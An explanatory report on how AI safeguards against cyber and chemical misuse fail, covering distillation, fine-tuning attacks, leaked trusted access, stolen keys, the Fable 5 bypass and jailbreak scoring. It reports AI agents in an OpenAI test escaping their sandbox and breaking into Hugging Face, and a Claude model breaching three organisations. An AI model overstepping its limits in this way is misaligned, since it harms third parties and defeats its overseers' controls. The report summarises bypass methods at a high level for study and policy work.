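In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. For campaigns of 200 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 20 million, more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February, while a 99% cut would leave 2 million. The estimate depends on how well Anthropic can measure the harvesting it fails to stop.

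### How harmless answers can teach a harmful skill

A company copying Claude's coding ability needs a great deal of data, but someone who wants to improve a model at one dangerous task may need much less, and may not have to ask the stronger model for anything dangerous. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They collected a protected model's answers to harmless questions from a neighbouring subject and used them to fine-tune open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed. They then tested the fine-tuned models on eight chemical weapons tasks.

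They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the training closed:

share recovered = (trained weak model − original weak model) ÷ (strong model − original weak model)

If the weak model scores 2, the strong model scores 6, and training lifts the weak model to 4, then training has recovered half the gap. The strong model in the main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%.

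The researchers checked whether the attacker needed the stronger model. Training the weak model on chemistry textbooks or on its own answers improved it little or made it worse. They also controlled for answer length, since a grader can mistake a longer answer for a better one.

The same Llama model recovered more, 71.1%, when it was trained on harmless answers from a newer teacher, Claude Opus 4. The upper end of the scale is still the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this figure does not mean that Llama came within 29% of Opus 4. The improvement with a newer teacher means that an open-weight model can become more dangerous, without any change to its own design, when someone else releases a better model for it to learn from.

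Training on harmless answers helped less when their subject was further from the harmful one. Answers about biology or a more distant branch of chemistry recovered only about 7% to 17% of the gap. None of the training brought the open-weight models up to the level of the best models of the time. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers from the same teacher, so safeguards that blocked the harmful answers reduced the gain by about a third. But training on harmless answers from Opus 4 improved the weak model more than training on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the improvement in the teacher more than offset the effect of the safeguards.

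Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a model protected by an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, which had held up well against jailbreaks. It refused more than 99% of their original harmless questions, so it would also have turned away many honest chemistry students. Another set of harmless questions got through, and training on the answers still recovered 49.0% of the gap, about as much as training on answers from an unguarded model.

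The danger posed by the trained models is less certain. An AI model graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers. Its preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time, but always choosing the longer answer would have matched 72% of the time. It also lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers deliberately inserted. This is a serious weakness, because one wrong detail can make a procedure useless. The study is good evidence that the training transfers chemical knowledge, but much weaker evidence that anyone could follow the resulting instructions successfully.

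Anthropic's safeguards may also miss this method. The researchers used thousands of answers, while even the smallest campaign that Anthropic described in February involved more than 150,000 exchanges, so a system that looks for industrial volume might not detect it. Fable's broad science classifier could have given some accidental protection. It passed questions to Opus 4.8, which kept Fable's own answers from anyone who wanted to train a model on them, though Opus 4.8 is itself newer than any Claude model in the study. As Anthropic narrows such blocks to help honest scientists, more of Fable's harmless scientific answers become available as training data.

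## What goes wrong when some users get fewer restrictions?

Companies offer less restricted models to defenders because defenders need the same skills that attackers would misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. A model that refused to look for flaws could not have done this. OpenAI similarly argues that security teams need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed.

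Vetting also lets a company keep its public model strict. Without a separate route for professional security testers, the company would have to either loosen that model for everyone or turn the testers away.

The head start that defenders get is valuable only if they use it in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy in which selected defenders receive a model first and everyone else receives it later. Early access gives them an exclusive advantage only if they put their protections in place before attackers obtain a comparable model some other way, and before the general release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the release comes after τ years, the chance of a real head start is:

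P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95). If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the general release also comes after six months, the chance of a head start is about 52%. These numbers are illustrative, because Commey assumed the baseline rate rather than measuring it.

Commey's model leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. They can be included by adding their rate to the attackers' rate, because the rates of independent routes add up in this model. If leaks doubled the attackers' rate, the chance of a head start would fall from 52% to 44%. Leaks by members can therefore reduce the benefit of a trusted access programme.

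On a public model, a classifier checks every request. For vetted users, the company switches off some checks and relies more on knowing who the customer is, on the customer keeping the account secure, and on the conduct of partners and contractors. Someone who gets past these other safeguards has the customer's permissions and may not need a jailbreak.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of this kind involved Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarised Bloomberg's reporting for Fortune. A handful of people in a private Discord chat, including a third-party contractor for Anthropic, got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

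Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos Preview continuously since the release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* added that Anthropic had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

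The group seems to have gotten in by combining the contractor's access with the guess. By this account, it did not have to persuade the model to do anything or defeat a classifier, so better safeguards on individual requests would not have kept it out. The lack of reported damage reflects how the members chose to use the model, and a criminal group with the same access could have used it to cause damage.

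The continued access is also worrying. A developer can cut off an intruder using a hosted model, but only after noticing the intrusion. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that the company may have learned of it from outside.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. For example, if 2,000 people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the probability of at least one leak would be about 86%.

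Yet the reported access came through an Anthropic contractor, not through one of the 40 companies, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. This is speculation, although a state could also recruit a contractor or steal a contractor's login.

### Stolen keys and illegal resellers

Customers who use a model through an API identify themselves with a key, a secret code that their software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer, and the provider bills the customer for them.

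*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys rather than on a model the seller hosts. The security company Bitsight found it for sale on a restricted criminal forum. The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings across 199 systems, but Bitsight could not verify that figure.

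According to Pogorelec, this arrangement bypasses the provider's safety training. A stolen key wouldn't do that by itself, because the requests still go to the same model, with the same refusals, and through the classifiers that apply to that account. The thief mainly gains anonymity. If the provider detects an attack and bans the account, the victim loses access and the thief can switch to another key.

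A stolen key is more dangerous when it belongs to a vetted customer, because the thief may also get that customer's exemptions. OpenAI requires individuals using its most permissive models to log in with a phishing-resistant method, but this alone does not protect a leaked key, because software can use the key without logging in again.

Resellers sell access to people who would not steal a key themselves. One reseller that Bitsight examined offered open-weight and commercial models for around ten cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). For GLM, it charged $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official API. The low GLM price doesn't prove theft, because anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model and set a price. Very low prices for closed commercial models are more suspicious, because a reseller can't run those models itself. It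 may be using stolen or fraudulent accounts, or secretly supplying a cheaper model.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked resold access to real attacks. Its officials reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quoted them as saying that attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Developers had designed the hacking software for authorised security tests. The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

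Two months earlier, in September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, but that AI made the attackers faster, cheaper to operate and more persistent. Their activity was also noisy, which helped defenders detect it, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

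The NCSC's statement is good evidence that criminals use resold access, but it doesn't show how often they do. It mentions resellers alongside open models, and other evidence suggests open models are important. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that attackers often used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

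Bitsight found a similar pattern in criminals' discussions on 16 underground forums from February to August. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, especially among skilled users. Talk about jailbreaks grew by about three quarters and remained the largest AI topic. Forum posts are evidence of interest rather than attacks, but they suggest that criminals still want access to protected models as well as models they can run without a provider.

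Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets also sell jailbroken models and complete AI hacking services. Buyers of these services don't have to find a jailbreak or open an account. The provider therefore learns less from an account check, because the person who passes it may be acting for many others.

### Have vetted customers misused their access?

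Stolen access is different from misuse by a customer who passed the checks, whether honestly or by deceiving the company. There is little public evidence on misuse by vetted customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, who used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

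This is mildly reassuring about Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. But the report describes only the most notable and novel cases, and partners had no access to Mythos until April, four months into the period. The result also doesn't show whether anyone misused the looser safeguards that approved customers received on Opus and Sonnet, because the report includes cases involving both lines of models.

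Misuse by vetted customers may also be harder to detect, because the company already allows them to make requests it would block from other users. To spot misuse, it would need evidence about the target or the customer's authorisation.

Stricter identity checks can also create problems for legitimate users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported in October that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after such checks. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, so the complaints do not establish what its rule was. They still illustrate a difficulty with judging people by their documents, since a passport does not show what someone plans to do with a model.

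### Fine-tuning as a separate tier

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains a private version of the model on them without handing over the weights. This is a separate tier because the customer can change how the model behaves, including whether it refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse far less often than the public model, and fine-tuning access gives customers a limited form of this ability.

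In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues from FAR.AI and other organisations tested what a malicious customer could do with fine-tuning access. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. They also tested an open-weight model from DeepSeek for comparison.

Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request on a standard test of harmful behaviour. They scored at most 6% for harmfulness, which depends on whether a model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. After fine-tuning, every model scored above 80% and refused very few requests. The customer's version of a closed model was then about as compliant as an altered open-weight model.

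OpenAI and Anthropic screened the training data, but the researchers got harmful examples past both companies' checks. Anthropic's screening had apparently stopped an earlier attempt. Google did not block harmful data before training.

The scores are better evidence that the models refuse less than that they are dangerously capable. An AI model graded the answers, and the researchers found that it could give poor ones high marks. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% even though fine-tuning had made its responses much worse. The researchers therefore read answers from the version they reported and confirmed that these were typically detailed.

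A developer that hosts fine-tuning still runs the altered model and can check its answers, a safeguard it loses when it publishes the weights. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on those answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, and they criticised the companies for not having one. They did not think a filter would stop every more sophisticated attack.

All three closed models are several generations old, so the test cannot show how well companies check fine-tuning at the end of 2026. The more lasting lesson is that if customers can remove a model's refusals through fine-tuning, testing only the refusing version beforehand underestimates the risk. The researchers recommended that developers also test what the model can do without refusals.

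### Models with safeguards off inside the company

Developers often have the least restricted access. They test a model with some safeguards off to find out how dangerous it could be, because a model that refuses the tasks would appear less capable than it is. During these tests, they rely on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm.

Both failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that, starting on July 8, AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to their test tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and private data, including four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering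 with its public models and datasets.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the tests. The incident therefore differs from misuse, in which a person directs a model to cause harm. It still shows what can happen when a company removes safeguards for a good reason and the remaining protections fail.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use with full safeguards, also took part, but without classifiers and with reduced refusals. OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. This is the company's judgement of its own safeguards, but it is consistent with the fact that they were deliberately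 left out of the test.

OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the same hacking evaluation. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They introduced fixes, and tests resumed on July 7, a day before the events that led to the intrusion began. OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

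Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In each case, the model reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's security depended partly on an outside company.

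Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, according to Martin's September article. In most cases across the four companies, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. Companies therefore can't assume that only exceptionally capable models need strong isolation.

### When defenders are the ones locked out

Hugging Face had the opposite problem when it investigated the attack. Hosted models blocked its requests, so it had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. With GLM-5.2, the work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

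Some security experts saw this as evidence that safeguards favour attackers. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at Cequence Security, pointed out that the attacking agent had no usage restrictions, while Hugging Face's investigation ran into them. He was right, but the agent came from a company's internal test, not from a criminal who had bypassed public safeguards, so making those safeguards stricter would not have stopped it. Fewer restrictions on the public model would have helped Hugging Face investigate.

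Diana Kelley, who holds the same post at Noma Security, argued that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She overstated the case, because OpenAI had opened its trusted access programme in February. But OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack, and such a programme is of little use to defenders who haven't joined before an incident begins. Even Anthropic's current two-day target for individual applications to Defense Access would be slow compared with the hours that Hugging Face needed.

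The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts efforts to secure software. The incident clearly shows how inconvenient unequal access can be, but it is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because Hugging Face had a good substitute and had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing events when OpenAI's team contacted it.

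More generally, in Commey's model, restricting an AI model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the baseline, attackers are assumed to take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, but whether attackers gain an advantage will depend on the defender. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, and it had the staff and hardware to run one at short notice. A hospital with a small IT department would probably depend much more on a provider's approval.

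## Does a bypass matter if a weaker model can do the same?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to find software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for almost three weeks. Anthropic argued that the bypass was harmless because weaker models could find the same flaws. The public evidence supports this for what the researchers got from Fable, but it is a much weaker guide to what the next bypass might produce.

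### From release to suspension

In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the events for Fortune. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Amazon, one of its largest investors, began testing the safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way around them and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

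The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and gave it 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

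Few outsiders have seen Amazon's report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because one way to test a repair is to check whether the attack still works.

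Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she argued that blocking such requests would make the model worse at defence. She is well qualified to judge, though she saw the report only because Anthropic chose to show it to her. She also described planted flaws, while Anthropic's first statement mentioned only minor flaws that were already known. The planted flaws were new, so Fable could not have learned about them from public write-ups. That makes the result slightly more impressive, although planted flaws can be easy to spot.

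### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the controls, and only some depend on what Amazon found. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

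Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Anthropic's argument would fail, because weaker models cannot match Mythos. But Moussouris's reading of the report contradicts Fox's description, and CyberScoop noted that the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

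CyberScoop gave a more defensible reason: the report had convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous capabilities were imminent. On this view, the problem was how easy it was to get past Fable's safeguards, not the flaws it found.

Another concern was who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, to which Anthropic then added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Concern about access helps explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, since partners who already have a version with fewer classifiers have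 little use for a way around Fable's.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the suspension and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

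Critics also objected to the procedure. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. A congressional letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action a significant new use of export control authority. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. These objections would apply even if the bypass had been dangerous, so they don't help settle how serious it was.

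### How Fable came back

The government first relaxed the controls on the stronger model, Mythos 5. On June 26, it allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the second letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, agree on release procedures with the government and disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

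Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic in close cooperation with the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* pointed out that Fable could still find the flaws and that the repair, a classifier tuned to one known technique, does nothing about undiscovered ones. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named as one of the models able to find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the repair took almost nothing away from them, while honest programmers were interrupted more often.

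Searching for vulnerabilities, the main behaviour in Amazon's report, was grounds for a worldwide suspension. About three months later, in September, it became a permitted use in Fable 5.1.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic argues that a bypass of a stronger model provides no uplift if an attacker can get the same result from a model that is easier to use. It therefore gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named reproduced the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's cheapest line.

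Five of those eight models were Anthropic's own, so the company was partly using its weaker products to show that a bypass of its strongest one was harmless. But two OpenAI models and Kimi gave the same result, so the argument does not depend on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had also said in June that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. An attacker who wanted these particular results had no reason to use Fable, and US export controls on Anthropic did not restrict Kimi.

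Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This follows if the UK AI Security Institute is right that it has broken every system it tested. A government that wants to act on only some jailbreaks needs a way to tell them apart.

A bypass of Fable can look less important when a weaker model can do the same, but only because models with weaker protection are already causing harm. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a weaker Claude model to infect a machine with ransomware in a demonstration that week.

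### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker AI models, can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
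| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

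A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at using language models. For example, a technique that produces expert attack code only after days of expert prompting gives a large gain but is hard to use.

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

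A capability gain of zero overrides the addition. Scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would be rated CJS-0. It is unclear from the draft whether assessors can still raise the level after a zero.

### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic illustrated the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and uses it to find Log4Shell, which Anthropic assumes no other tool can find at that time. The attacker learns a way into a huge number of systems that nobody is defending, so capability gain is high and the other three scores count towards the level.

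Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. The tools available to everyone else have since changed, because Log4Shell is now public and every vulnerability scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Checking whether a weaker model can do the same is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. A security team with ten reports should start with the one that gives attackers something new. But the check covers only one output at one date, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the technique is. A technique that finds Log4Shell now might later find an unknown flaw of the same kind.

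Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The CVSS base score describes properties of the flaw itself and is supposed to stay constant, while separate measures cover changing circumstances. Anthropic's draft instead starts with changing circumstances, which can end the assessment.

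Others have since proposed their own versions. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three axes in Anthropic's draft.

During the suspension, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published a different scheme. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes judging a jailbreak by how widely it works, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, and how many people could reproduce it. It also proposes a measure missing from Anthropic's draft, depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. The CNAS scheme considers what is already available elsewhere, but has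 no rule that this alone ends the assessment. An easily copied jailbreak that works through a long agent task would still stand out, even if its first known output was harmless.

It also matters who assesses a bypass, because capability gain leaves room for judgement. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the July leaderboard, and tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave argues that companies evaluate reports behind closed doors and have an incentive to play down their severity. In his experience, they listen but dispute how serious a finding is. A company whose model has just been broken benefits from a zero on the first axis. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce the attack, try variants and test it on other companies' models.

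### Equal outputs, unequal models

Anthropic showed that weaker models could match Fable on the tasks in Amazon's report, but not that they match it in general. According to Fortune (2026), Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test ranges. Because the tasks in Amazon's report involved simple flaws that weaker models could also handle, they don't show how useful a bypass of Fable would be on difficult ones.

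Anthropic's explanation that the technique only reached into Fable's safety margin may well be right. The most direct check would be to use the same technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes tests of other models on Amazon's flaws, but not this one.

Reliability matters even when two models can produce identical output. In the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. One success from each would look the same. But if an attack needs five steps in a row, each as hard as this one and independent of the others, the chances of completing it are:

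0.98⁵ ≈ 90% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.52⁵ ≈ 4% for Opus 5

If the attacker can try again after a failure, the models differ only in how many attempts they need. Opus 5 would need 1.9 attempts per success on average and Mythos 5.1 just over one. The stronger model therefore has the greatest advantage when a failed attempt crashes the target or alerts its defenders, as often happens in real intrusions.

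Speed has a similar effect. Two models may both turn a published security fix into an attack, but if one takes an hour and the other a month, only the faster one lets an attacker strike before most people install the update. The draft scale allows for this. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak can count as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. An assessor following the draft would have to measure those savings before giving a zero, which takes much more work than checking that another model can produce the same answer.

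### A baseline that keeps rising

The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months in hacking ability, so a jailbreak that scores high for capability gain today may score zero by next year, even if no one fixes it.

Each such score could be accurate and still miss a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new generation of models makes attackers 10% more effective than the last, and a weakly protected model catches up before the next generation appears. Each jailbreak would look minor, at 10% above the baseline, but after five generations attackers would be about 61% more effective (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Comparison with a fixed date, as in Anthropic's 2025 work on chemical and biological weapons, would show the whole increase. A fixed baseline is therefore better for judging whether the world is getting more dangerous, though a moving one is better for ranking this week's reports.

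The baseline also depends on whether a rival model is judged with its safeguards intact or bypassed. CNAS reported that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours for GPT-5.5, one of the models in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic did not need that jailbreak, because GPT-5.5 found Amazon's flaws without one. In a harder case, a company might count what a rival's model can do after a jailbreak. Poor safeguards at one company would then make a jailbreak at another count as less severe.

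According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already run, so a company cannot excuse a missing safeguard by pointing to a competitor that also lacks it.

### Can a harmless bypass warn of a harmful one?

The officials' fear that worse jailbreaks would follow is the best reason for taking Amazon's finding seriously. Even if a bypass produces only what a weaker model could, the developer would still want to know whether the same method gets past protections against more serious misuse.

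The more common minor bypasses are, the less finding one should raise concern about a dangerous one. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a dangerous jailbreak is close, and that if it is, testers are certain to find a minor one first. If testers would find a minor one 90% of the time anyway, finding it should raise the estimate to only about 22%. If they would otherwise find one just 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 45%. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If that is true, the lower estimate is closer to correct, and Amazon's report was weak evidence of a more dangerous jailbreak.

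The UK AI Security Institute gave a stronger warning. It said that two more days of testing had extended its own jailbreak of Fable, which then sometimes allowed "multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to CNAS, the first version, which worked for single exchanges, took a matter of hours. A limited bypass therefore became a more serious one within days, which shows how quickly skilled testers can make progress. However, "sometimes" suggests that the result was unreliable, and the technique was different from Amazon's. Comparison with weaker models is also of little use for this kind of finding, because the model was carrying out malicious steps instead of repairing code.

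Anthropic's draft addresses part of this problem by letting assessors raise the level when jailbreaks combine. The rule fits less well when a bypass might soon lead to something worse but has not yet done so. Testing variants before assigning a score, as CNAS recommends, would show whether the same bypass can also produce the worse result.

### Developers who point to one another

If one developer can excuse a bypass by pointing to a rival's model, the rival can do the same. For example, two companies might have models that can help equally with some attack. Protecting a model costs each company 2 units, and the attack does 10 units of harm unless both models refuse. A company that spends the 2 units prevents all 10 units of harm if its rival's model is protected, but none if it isn't, because attackers will use the rival's model instead. Each company therefore has good reason to protect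 its model only if the other does. Both models can stay unprotected even though both companies would prefer that both were protected.

The example assumes the models are interchangeable. When one is clearly more capable, its safeguards prevent harm whatever safeguards the others have, which is why Anthropic restricted Fable so heavily to begin with. The excuse that another model can do the same applies only as competitors catch up.

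Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect in February, applies similar reasoning to catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The third argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and kept the passage in version 3.4, in force since July.

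Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, so its claim is narrower than "safeguards are pointless if others lack them". It no longer promises to meet the more demanding industry-wide standards by itself, and some of these may be impossible for one company. Its announcement cited a RAND report that found the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

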